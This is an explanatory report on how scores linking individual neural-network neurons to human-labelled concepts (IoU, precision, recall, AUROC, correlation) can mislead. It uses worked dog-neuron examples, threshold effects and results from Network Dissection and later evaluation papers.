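# Statistical pitfalls in measuring how strongly individual neurons correspond to human-labelled concepts

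## What does a neuron–concept score measure?

A neuron–concept score measures how closely the activity of one neuron in an artificial neural network follows the presence of something people can name, such as a dog or a flight of stairs. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, use such scores to support claims like "this neuron detects dogs". The score compares the neuron's activations, which are its outputs for each input, with concept labels, which are usually 1 where the concept is present and 0 where it is absent. The activations and labels cover the same set of inputs, called the probing dataset, which need not be the network's training data.

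The word "neuron" is used broadly here. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define a unit as any part of a network that gives one number per input. This includes a direction, meaning a weighted sum of neurons, and a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. The score is calculated the same way for all of them. Convolutional image networks apply each filter at every position of the image, so a single channel yields a map of activations. Researchers either treat each position as a separate observation or pool the map into one number, its average or its maximum. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, average by default. In language models the observation is often a token, which is a word or a piece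 of one.

Concept labels can also be fractions between 0 and 1. When several people rate the same input, the label can be the share of them who saw the concept, and when a model does the labelling, it can be a probability. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore define a concept as a function that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1.

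People label neurons partly for practical reasons. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, list safety assessment, bias detection and model editing, and Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, add removing neurons that a model doesn't need. Good labels can also help explain what a model relies on. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, switched off the four units that mattered most to a scene classifier for recognising ski resorts, which detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Yan and colleagues imagine the harm a wrong label could do in a chest X-ray model, where a supposed "lung opacity" neuron in fact responds to markings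 peculiar to one hospital, so a clinician who trusts the label trusts the diagnosis for a bad reason. According to *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), practitioners often rely on automatic labels when they act on a model's internals. *LINE* (2026), a labelling method for vision neurons, still uses one of the scores defined below to compare its labels with those of rival methods.

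A neuron–concept score measures only how closely a neuron's activation corresponds to a concept. Huang and colleagues distinguish concepts a neuron encodes from concepts the model uses. They test for use by changing the neuron's activation and observing the model's output, much as in the ski-resort experiment. None of the scores in the rest of this section test for use in this way.

### Network Dissection, step by step

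In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed a fixed procedure for labelling image neurons. They treated each channel of a convolutional network as a segmentation program, which marks the pixels belonging to some object or material, and measured how well it segmented each of 1,197 concepts.

The concepts come from Broden, a dataset that combines five existing collections. Its labels name scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. Every pixel also has one of eleven colour names. Broden includes only labels with at least 10 images, but coverage is still very uneven, with an average of 59,250 images per colour and 38 per scene.

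The researchers run every Broden image through the network and collect each channel's activations at all positions. For each channel, they choose a threshold T such that P(a > T) = 0.005, which makes the channel active at the top 0.5% of positions. Because each channel has its own T, a channel with large outputs has no advantage over one with small outputs. Since the activation map is coarser than the image, they enlarge it to the size of the label mask by interpolation and count a pixel as active if its value reaches T.

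The next step compares the active pixels with the concept's pixels. With M(x) for the active pixels in image x and L(x) for the pixels that carry the concept, the score is intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The score is one ratio for the whole dataset, with the numerator and denominator each summed over all images before dividing. Images with large objects or large active regions therefore weigh more than they would in an average of single-image ratios.

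Some of Broden's source collections have no labels of some types, so Bau and colleagues compute each IoU only on images that have at least one label of the same category as the concept. Object labels, for example, come from only two of the five collections. When the concept is "dog", a channel's activity on a texture image that nobody has checked for objects does not affect its score. The threshold is still computed from all the images, so the active share in the images used for an IoU can differ from 0.5%.

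Bau and colleagues label each channel with the concept that has the highest IoU, and call the channel a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, gives the same two numbers, 0.005 and 0.04. Neither paper derives the 0.04 cut-off. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many detectors each network has but leave the ranking of the networks stable. This supports comparisons between networks more than it supports any single label.

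An IoU of 0.04 is a low threshold in absolute terms. If the active region and the concept cover equal areas, they reach it when a little under 8% of each overlaps the other. The examples that Bau and colleagues chose for their project page score higher, though not close to 1. These units, for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, have IoUs from 0.058 to 0.293, and both extremes are train units, in different networks. The team also asked people whether the labels fitted. Among units that earlier raters had found interpretable, new raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of one network and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% for descriptions written by humans.

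Bau and colleagues changed the procedure in their 2020 paper. They count a unit as active at the 1% of positions where its activation is highest, take the concept masks from a segmentation model that covers 1,825 concepts, and compute IoU on held-out images. They still leave units with an IoU below 0.04 out of their summary of detectors. An IoU of 0.05 therefore measures something different in the 2020 paper than it did in 2017.

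### A worked example

This example uses whole images because the arithmetic is easier to follow than with pixels. Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 photographs through a network and pools one channel, treated here as the neuron, into a single activation per photograph. She sets the threshold so that the neuron is active on 200 photographs, the top 2%. Human labellers marked 100 photographs as containing a dog, a prevalence of 1%. The neuron is active on 60 of those.

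| | Dog | No dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Neuron inactive | 40 | 9,760 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

If the neuron's activity were unrelated to dogs, the expected overlap would be 200 × 100 / 10,000 = 2 photographs. The actual overlap is thirty times that, so there is some correspondence between the neuron and dogs. The scores below are different ways of expressing how much.

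| Score | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of active images that contain the concept | 60 / 200 = 0.30 |
| Recall | share of images with the concept on which the neuron is active | 60 / 100 = 0.60 |
| IoU | images with both, divided by images with either | 60 / 240 = 0.25 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 60 / (200 + 100) = 0.40 |
| Accuracy | share of images on which activity and label agree | 9,820 / 10,000 = 98.2% |
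| Balanced accuracy | mean of recall and the share of concept-free images on which the neuron is inactive | (0.600 + 0.986) / 2 = 0.79 |
| Correlation, binarised | Pearson's correlation between the two columns of zeros and ones | 0.42 |

The last entry needs its formula. For two columns of zeros and ones, Pearson's correlation reduces to the counts in the two-by-two table:

(60 × 9,760 − 140 × 40) / √(200 × 9,800 × 100 × 9,900) = 580,000 / 1,392,982 ≈ 0.42

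Of the seven scores, only F1 and IoU carry the same information. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), here 0.50 / 1.25 = 0.40. Because F1 always rises with IoU, the two rank any set of neuron–concept pairs identically, as Oikarinen and colleagues prove. The other five scores range from 0.30 to 0.982 for the same neuron and concept. Accuracy is 0.982 mainly because it counts 9,760 photographs that have no dog and leave the neuron inactive among its 9,820 agreements. Precision, recall and IoU ignore those photographs. A different activation threshold would change all seven values.

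### Scores that use the raw activations

Thresholding discards information, because a photograph whose activation is just above the threshold counts the same as the one with the strongest activation in the dataset. Several scores avoid this by using the raw activations. Correlation usually means Pearson's correlation between the raw activations and the labels, and its value will generally differ from the 0.42 calculated from binarised activations.

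AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept has a higher activation than a randomly chosen input without it. Bykov and colleagues compute it by going through all such pairs and counting how often the input with the concept has the higher activation. A score of 1 means that every input with the concept ranks above every input without it, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

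The example has 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 pairs, and the two-by-two table determines the order within only some of them. Active dog photographs outrank inactive photographs without a dog in 60 × 9,760 = 585,600 pairs. Inactive dog photographs rank below active photographs without a dog in 40 × 140 = 5,600 pairs. In the other 398,800 pairs, both activations are on the same side of the threshold, so the table doesn't show which is higher. AUROC could therefore be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.99 with the same counts in the table.

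How ties are counted can change AUROC considerably. The formula of Bykov and colleagues gives no credit for a pair with equal activations, whereas that of Oikarinen and colleagues gives half. Ties are rare when activations vary continuously but common for a sparse-autoencoder feature, which outputs exactly zero on most inputs. If the neuron in the example output exactly zero on all 9,800 inactive photographs, its AUROC would be about 0.60 without credit for ties and about 0.79 with half credit.

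AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarizes precision across thresholds. The threshold starts above the highest activation and drops one photograph at a time. Recall rises by 1/100 each time the threshold passes a photograph with a dog. AUPRC is the average of the precisions at those 100 points, and some papers call it average precision. The example's table gives one point on this curve, a precision of 0.30 at a recall of 0.60. An unrelated neuron would have an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, 0.01 here, whereas its AUROC would be about 0.5 at any prevalence.

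A few less common scores also appear in the literature:

- Spearman correlation is Pearson's correlation after each column's values have given way to their ranks.
- Cosine similarity is the correlation formula without the step that subtracts each column's mean. On the binarised example it gives 60 / √(200 × 100), which is again 0.42.
- Mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it, so its size depends on the scale of the neuron's outputs.
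- Weighted pointwise mutual information, or WPMI, adds up over the active inputs the logarithm of the concept's probability, less a weighted logarithm of its average probability over the whole dataset. It needs labels that are probabilities.

### Two papers can swap precision and recall

Papers can use "precision" and "recall" in opposite ways, so anyone comparing published tables has to check which convention each one follows. Oikarinen and colleagues trace the confusion to a choice of viewpoint. The first treats the neuron as a classifier that predicts the concept, so the labels are the truth and the activations are the guesses. The second treats the explanation as a prediction of the neuron, so the activations are the truth. Both are legitimate, but switching from one to the other swaps precision and recall.

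This report uses the classifier view from here on, as in the table above. Precision is the share of inputs activating the neuron that contain the concept, and recall is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues define the terms the other way round, so the precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 they report for GPT-4's explanations of neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL are a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.50 here. Under their definitions, the dog neuron would have a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.30. Definitions can differ even between papers by the same people. The same three researchers wrote *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* and *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations* in a single year, and the two papers use the terms in opposite ways.

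IoU, F1, accuracy and correlation are the same from either viewpoint, but balanced accuracy, AUROC and AUPRC depend on the viewpoint. Oikarinen and colleagues call the AUROC and AUPRC of the previous paragraphs "Inverse AUC" and "Inverse AUPRC", and they call the balanced accuracy in the table "Inverse Balanced Accuracy". Their plain "AUC" instead measures how well the concept labels separate active inputs from inactive ones.

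### The score in the sample and the score in the population

The IoU of 0.25 describes 10,000 particular photographs, whereas "this neuron detects dogs" is a claim about photographs in general, including unlabelled ones. Yan and colleagues make this difference explicit by defining each score twice. The population score is defined over the distribution that the inputs come from. For IoU, it is the probability that an input both activates the neuron and contains the concept, divided by the probability that it does at least one of these. The sample score estimates the population score by replacing the probabilities with counts from the probing dataset. Another 10,000 photographs from the same source would give different counts, and perhaps an IoU of 0.22 or 0.29, but the population score would not change.

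A large probing dataset can make an estimate look more reliable than it is. Yan and colleagues treat precision, recall and IoU as versions of accuracy that use only part of the data. In the example, precision is calculated over 200 photographs, recall over 100 and IoU over 240, rather than over all 10,000.

The estimate must also refer to a defined population. The theory of Yan and colleagues assumes inputs drawn independently from one distribution. Broden merges five collections that different teams built for different purposes, and it is hard to name a population that it randomly samples, other than "images like those in Broden". An IoU from Broden describes a neuron's behaviour on Broden, but its relevance to the images that a network processes in use is a further assumption.

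A single published score omits much of this information. Oikarinen and colleagues group the differences between evaluations into four kinds: the score itself, the source of the concept labels, the granularity (pixels, tokens or whole inputs) and the probing dataset. For example, a 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues evaluates one unit as an airplane detector in two ways. On pixels of scene photographs, with masks from a segmentation model, the unit has an IoU of 9.0%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with one class label each, its peak activation separates the two airplane classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Both figures are correct, but a reader might think the unit a poor airplane detector from the first alone and a good one from the second alone.

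The list should also include the activation threshold, how maps are pooled, and any selection of inputs. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found test examples in the automatic scoring of sparse-autoencoder features that were built in a way that lets a simple rule score well without using the explanation. A score also depends on how the researcher chose the neuron and concept. The dog example assumed one neuron and one concept, both fixed before looking at the data, whereas Network Dissection compares each channel with 1,197 concepts and reports the highest IoU.

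## Why do different scores disagree about the same neuron?

Scores disagree because they penalise different labelling mistakes. For a neuron that responds only to pets, the label "animal" is too broad and "dog" is too narrow. Some scores drop in response to only one of these mistakes, and some barely drop in response to either when the concept is rare.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary "pets" neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat. The table gives the neuron's scores for four labels, using the classifier view's definitions of precision and recall (the paper swaps the two names).

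| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 1 |
| animal | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.50 |

Precision is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", because every image that activates the neuron shows a pet, and therefore an animal. Someone who looks only at the active images has no reason to prefer "pet" over "animal". Recall is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat", because the neuron is active on every dog and every cat. IoU is the only one of the three scores that is 1 for "pet" alone.

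A neuron's label can be too narrow or too broad. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, and a label that names only one of those things is too narrow. The label "bird" is too broad for a neuron that responds only to flying birds.

### Deleting and doubling the labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two checks. Both start with a neuron and its correct concept, then change the labels but not the activations. The missing-labels test imitates a label that is too narrow by changing each positive label to 0 with a probability of one half. The extra-labels test imitates a label that is too broad by giving positive labels to randomly chosen inputs without the concept until there are about twice as many positives.

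A good score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale every score to run from 0 to 1 and count a fall only if it exceeds 0.001. A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

In the worked example, the dog neuron was active on 60 photographs with a dog and 140 without, and inactive on 40 with a dog, out of 10,000 photographs. Deleting half the dog labels leaves 50 on average, 30 of them on photographs where the neuron was active. Doubling the number of labels adds 100, of which only one or two fall on photographs where the neuron was active.

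| Score | Original labels | Half deleted | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| IoU | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Correlation, binarised | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.793 | 0.791 | 0.646 |

IoU and correlation fall clearly both when the labels are doubled and when half of them are deleted. Precision rises slightly after the doubling. The deletion leaves recall unchanged and barely changes accuracy or balanced accuracy.

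Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on eight sets of units, including output and hidden units of image classifiers, units trained to detect bird attributes, and the next-token outputs of two versions of GPT-2. The table shows the share of neurons for which each score decreased, averaged over the eight sets. It uses this report's names for the scores.

| Score | Fell after deletion | Fell after doubling | Verdict |
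|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| AUPRC, reversed | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | borderline |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
| AUROC, reversed | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
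| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fails |

AUROC, which Oikarinen and colleagues call "inverse AUC", fails on labels that are too narrow. The score they call "AUC" swaps the roles of activations and labels, and it fails on labels that are too broad.

AUPRC can be reversed in the same way, and only the reversed version passes. With labels of 0 and 1 and a fixed activation threshold, the reversed version equals precision × recall, plus (1 − precision) × the share of inputs on which the neuron is active. For the dog neuron that is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.19. The AUPRC defined earlier, which averages precision as the activation threshold drops, also does well on the real units. It fails on a simulated neuron whose concept is present in half of the inputs, because doubling that concept's positive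 labels puts one on nearly every input.

A percentage near 50 in the table often reflects luck. Random deletion removes active and inactive dog photographs in the same proportion on average, so it doesn't change average recall. Oikarinen and colleagues mostly used a single random deletion per neuron, so recall rose for some neurons and fell for others.

Random labels only roughly imitate a wrong concept, so the researchers repeated the tests with real concepts. They replaced each ImageNet class with the next broader category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. IoU fell on 99.8% of neurons and precision fell on none, as with random labels. When they used real subclasses instead of deleting labels at random, IoU fell on 91.6% of neurons.

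IoU passes the test on average, but on the output units of one scene classifier, it fell for only 56.8% of neurons after deletion. This can happen when the threshold is so strict that the neuron is active on far fewer inputs than contain the concept. IoU is then almost equal to recall, which deletion leaves unchanged on average. Oikarinen and colleagues also did not independently know the right concept for each hidden unit, so they used the one with the highest IoU, which favours IoU in those two sets.

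### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Most of the failures happen because the concept is absent from nearly all the inputs. A neuron's accuracy, for example, comes mostly from photographs that have no dog and don't activate it. A neuron that never activates agrees with the labels on all 9,900 photographs without a dog, so its accuracy is 99.0%, higher than the dog neuron's 98.2%.

Changing the labels of a rare concept therefore barely changes accuracy. For a perfect neuron, active on exactly the inputs with the concept, deleting half of the concept's labels lowers accuracy by half the concept's prevalence. The drop is 0.005 for a concept in 1% of inputs and 0.0005 for one in 0.1%, the prevalence of a single ImageNet class. The second drop is below the 0.001 needed to count as a fall. IoU for the same neuron drops from 1 to 0.5 at any prevalence. If a neuron is active on fewer than half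 the inputs with the concept, the deletion raises its accuracy.

AUROC has a similar weakness, because it compares each input that has the concept with every input that lacks it. Suppose a neuron has an AUROC of A for dogs, and half of the 100 dog labels disappear. The 9,900 photographs without a dog still count as negatives, and a dog photograph outranks one of them with probability A. The 50 photographs that lost their labels now count as negatives too. They still show dogs, so a labelled dog photograph outranks one of them only half the time:

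new AUROC = (9,900 × A + 50 × 0.5) / 9,950

Even for a perfect neuron, with A = 1, the result is 0.9975. At a prevalence of 0.1% it would be 0.99975.

A neuron can also have a high AUROC when its strongest activations have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose 495 photographs without a dog activate the neuron most strongly, followed by the 100 dog photographs and then the other 9,405 photographs without a dog. Each dog photograph outranks 9,405 of the 9,900 photographs without a dog, so the AUROC is 0.95. But none of the 200 photographs that activate the neuron most strongly contains a dog, and the neuron's precision at the example's threshold is 0.

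The experiments fit this account. On the output units of an ImageNet classifier, AUROC fell for only 21% of neurons after deletion, and accuracy fell for none. For the bird attributes, each present in at least 5% of the images, AUROC fell for every neuron, and accuracy fell for 87% of neurons in one set and 100% in the other. Correlation also fails the extra-labels test when it is computed over a sample with many inputs that strongly activate the neuron, a common shortcut in language-model studies.

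Oikarinen and colleagues attribute Spearman correlation's failure to the many inputs that neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept, but the way they rank ties also seems to be part of the cause. In the usual version, tied values share their average rank. If both variables contain only zeros and ones, that version equals Pearson's correlation exactly. Their simulated neurons meet this condition, yet at a prevalence of 0.1%, deletion lowers the rescaled Pearson correlation by 0.147 and the Spearman correlation by only 0.0006. Tied inputs must therefore have received different ranks, in an order unrelated to the concept. The result is weak evidence about Spearman correlation with average ranks, which would need a separate test.

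### Neurons whose concept is known

The label tests check whether a score falls when the labels get worse. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each score picks out the right concept among many real candidates. They used units whose concept they knew in advance, mostly the output units of classifiers, where the unit for "goldfish" is supposed to detect goldfish. They scored every unit against every candidate concept, over a million pairs.

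A good score should put the correct pairs at the top of the list. The researchers measured this with AUPRC again, now applied to pairs instead of inputs. The result is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect one, and near 0 for random guessing. They averaged it over ten combinations of network, dataset and source of labels:

| Score | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 |
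| Cosine similarity | 0.867 |
| AUPRC, reversed | 0.841 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.814 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.809 |
| Recall | 0.804 |
| AUROC, reversed | 0.765 |
| AUROC | 0.757 |
| Accuracy | 0.722 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.695 |
| AUPRC | 0.690 |
| Precision | 0.672 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 |

The scores that passed the label tests take the top four places, but recall, which fails one of the tests, is only 0.01 behind IoU. Correlation's lead over IoU is larger, and Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that IoU loses useful information through thresholding and that no single activation threshold suits every neuron. They had already chosen the threshold settings that worked best on a random 5% of the units with known concepts, which a researcher studying unexplained hidden neurons can't do.

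Output units are an easy case because training pushes each of them towards one class, and the candidate classes seldom overlap. In the simplest test, which uses 1,000 ImageNet output units with human labels, about half of the scores tie at 0.9989. The tied scores separate once the researchers add 400 broader categories, both as units and as candidate labels. Correlation drops to 0.940, IoU to 0.876 and precision to 0.083. Precision falls so far because a unit for one class gets the same precision for the broader category as for its own class. AUPRC as defined here falls from 0.9999, the highest of all the scores, to 0.113. Hidden neurons often respond to mixtures and partial matches, so the second test is probably the better guide to them, but neither test includes any ordinary hidden neurons.

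Cosine similarity ranks second but has a serious flaw. It depends on the neuron's mean activation because its formula doesn't subtract the mean. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the units trained on bird attributes, a change that the next layer could cancel by adjusting its constants. The result for cosine similarity dropped from 0.90 to 0.04 in their table (their text gives a steeper drop), while the results for every other score stayed the same. A neuron with a high average activation has a high cosine similarity with any concept that is nearly always present. Cosine similarity still passes both label tests, which supports the researchers' caution that passing is necessary for a reliable score but not sufficient.

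### Supposed object detectors in three image networks

Psychologists had warned about disagreeing scores some years earlier. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures of selectivity to the same units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They recorded the activations of 5,210 hidden units on 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly.

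They compared the following measures:

- Localist selectivity requires every image of one class to activate the unit more than any other image does.
- Precision is the share of the 60 most activating images that belong to one class. A 2015 paper by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had called a unit an object detector if this share exceeded 0.75.
- Class-conditional mean activation selectivity, or CCMAS, is the difference between the mean activation on the class and the mean on everything else, divided by the sum of the two means.
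- Recall at perfect precision is the share of the class that activates the unit more than any image from another class does.
- Maximum informedness is the highest value, over all classes and thresholds, of recall + specificity − 1. Specificity is the share of images outside the class on which the unit is inactive.

They also had a generative network produce images that activate each unit strongly, and asked volunteers whether the images had an object in common. For 59% of the output units, at least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object. The same was true for fewer than 5% of the units in the two hidden layers tested.

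The measures often disagreed. In one hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any layer was localist. Across units, precision had a correlation of 0.38 with CCMAS and 0.15 with maximum informedness. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for a Monarch butterfly unit with a precision of 0.97.

The scores for another butterfly unit differ widely. Of its 60 most activating images, 59 are Monarchs, a precision of 0.98, and its CCMAS is 0.92. But the dataset has 1,241 Monarchs, so those 59 give a recall, or hit rate, of only 0.05. Part of this gap comes from the threshold, since 60 images can include at most 60 of the 1,241 Monarchs. The rest of the distribution gives better reason to doubt that the unit detects Monarchs, because they appear at every level of activation and 72 of them produce an activation of exactly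 zero.

Lowering the threshold raises recall but greatly reduces precision. Gale and colleagues found the highest maximum informedness, 0.91, in a third unit that responds to Monarchs. With that score, the unit could be active on at most 9% of the other images, but 9% of 720,295 images is about 64,800, over fifty times the number of Monarchs. They report a "false alarm rate" above 99% at this threshold, meaning the share of images activating the unit that show something else, or 1 − precision. (The term usually means the share of images without the concept that activate the unit.) Their counts imply a rate of at most about 98%, but the unit is a poor detector either way.

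Gale and colleagues then tested two later classifiers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Network Dissection had labelled 49 units in these networks as bus detectors because each had an IoU of at least 0.04. The researchers measured the units' activations on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 from the three bus classes. For every unit, buses made up at most 58% of the 100 images that activated it most. In the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, the unit with the highest IoU for buses (0.11) had no buses among its top 100 images.

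This comparison puts the units at a disadvantage because the IoU was measured on pixels in Broden, while the later check used whole photographs with one label each. A bus in the background of a photograph labelled as something else therefore counts as a mistake. By chance, 100 images would include 0.3 buses on average, so 58 is a strong association. Gale and colleagues accept that the units respond to features more common in one class than in others, and that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is a matter of terminology. Their evidence is a reason not to infer, from precision in the top images or an IoU just above 0.04, that a unit responds to most members of a class and little else.

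### Which score answers which question

Each score is a reasonable answer to some question, and trouble starts when a researcher uses it to answer another.

| Question | Score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| When the neuron is active, is the concept usually present? | Precision | Inputs with the concept on which the neuron is inactive |
| When the concept is present, is the neuron usually active? | Recall | Active inputs without the concept |
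| Do the active inputs and the inputs with the concept coincide? | IoU or F1 | Differences in strength among active inputs |
| Does activation rise and fall with the concept over all inputs? | Correlation | Which kind of mistake lowers the score |
| Does an input with the concept usually activate the neuron more than one without it? | AUROC | Whether a rare concept accounts for the strongest activations |
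| How much does the concept raise the average activation? | Mean activation difference | How many other inputs activate the neuron as strongly |

Researchers often choose a score based on how much labelling it requires. To measure precision, people need to label only the active inputs, 200 photographs in the example, whereas recall, IoU and correlation require labels for all 10,000. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a score that passes both of their tests. Most studies had measured precision or something close to it, so they could not rule out labels that are too broad.

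Free-text labels are also hard to score because there may be no dataset labelled for a concept such as "rusty bicycle at night". *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures from the label, then compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. It reports AUROC and the difference in mean activation divided by the standard deviation on the ordinary photographs. For the output units of one classifier, the true class had an average AUROC of 0.98 and a random class 0.47. However, a random class is easy to distinguish from the true one. For a general dog neuron, a label naming a single breed could have as high an AUROC as "dog", because the generated pictures would still show dogs.

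Both of these scores fail the missing-labels test because they ignore missing labels. This helps here, since some of the ordinary photographs contain the concept without anyone having marked it, but it also biases the scores towards narrow labels. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a labelling method for vision neurons, reports mean activation, AUROC and correlation together because a neuron with a high mean activation for one label may respond as strongly to many others. The three are not interchangeable. In the experiments of *LINE*, the AUROC and mean activation difference of a neuron's label correlated only weakly with its correlation score.

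Even a score that passes both tests can be the same for neurons that make different kinds of errors. The dog neuron's IoU would be 0.25 if it were active on just 25 photographs, all with dogs, or on 400 photographs that included all 100 dogs. In the first case, every active photograph would have a dog, but the neuron would miss three-quarters of the dogs. In the second, it would miss none, but three-quarters of the active photographs would have no dog. Reporting precision and recall next to the IoU distinguishes the two cases.

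## How much does the result depend on the activation threshold?

The dog neuron's precision of 0.30 and recall of 0.60 hold only at the threshold that counts it as active on the top 2% of photographs. The data don't determine which threshold to use. Suppose the researcher tries a stricter threshold and a looser one on the same 10,000 photographs, 100 of which contain a dog.

| Threshold | Active | Active, with a dog | Precision | Recall | IoU | Correlation, binarised |
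|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Top 2% | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Top 5% | 500 | 80 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The activations and labels are the same in every row, but the IoU in the first row is twice that in the last. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision falls. Recall can't fall because lowering the threshold only adds active photographs. Precision falls here because dogs are scarcer further down the ranking. They appear in 70% of the top 50 photographs, 17% of the next 150 and 7% of the next 300.

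Lowering the threshold can raise or lower IoU. If I photographs are active and show a dog, and U photographs are active or show a dog, then IoU is I / U. Adding k active photographs with a dog and m without one changes it to (I + k) / (U + m), which is higher only if k / m exceeds the old IoU. Going from the top 0.5% to the top 2% adds 25 photographs with a dog and 125 without. IoU falls because 25 / 125 is 0.20, which is below the old IoU of 0.30. For a neuron whose dog photographs were spread more evenly down the ranking, the looser threshold would give the higher IoU.

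### The highest IoU a threshold allows

A threshold also limits how high IoU can go. Suppose a neuron is active at a share a of all locations, and the concept is present at a share p. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

IoU ≤ min(a, p) / max(a, p)

and a perfect score is possible only when a and p are equal. In Network Dissection, where a = 0.005, a concept can reach the 0.04 cut-off only if p is at most 0.005 / 0.04 = 12.5% and at least 0.04 × 0.005 = 0.02%. Outside those limits no channel can pass, however well it fits the concept.

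| Share of locations with the concept | Highest IoU, top 0.5% active | Highest IoU, top 1% active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The limit on IoU can be low for colours. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9.1% of the pixels. If a channel is active on 0.5% of pixels and all of them have one such colour, its IoU is still only about 0.055. The limits for objects are approximate, because the share of active pixels can differ from 0.5% in the images that Bau and colleagues use to compute an IoU. Enlarging the activation map also changes this share slightly.

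The ceiling affects whether a common criticism of Network Dissection is right. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the 0.04 cut-off "surprisingly low" and objects that even the best example units match human concepts only to about 30%. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, no channel can exceed 0.10, so 0.04 is 40% of the maximum. For a concept that covers 0.5%, the ceiling is 1 and the criticism is right. The same cut-off is therefore stricter for some concepts than for others.

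The ceiling is useful for interpreting an IoU, but dividing the IoU by it creates a worse score. In the dog example, the ratio is 0.61 at the top 0.5%, 0.50 at the top 2% and 0.77 at the top 5%, so the loosest threshold now looks best. A neuron active on all 10,000 photographs would get a perfect ratio, because its IoU and its ceiling would both be 0.01.

### From scores to a count of detectors

The 0.04 cut-off converts a continuous score into a yes or no, so the number of detectors depends on how many units score close to it. MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a results page for one convolutional layer, lists six units for grass, five for trees, four for roads and three for water. Raising the cut-off to 0.065 would leave eight of those 18 units and no tree detectors, since the best tree unit has an IoU of 0.06.

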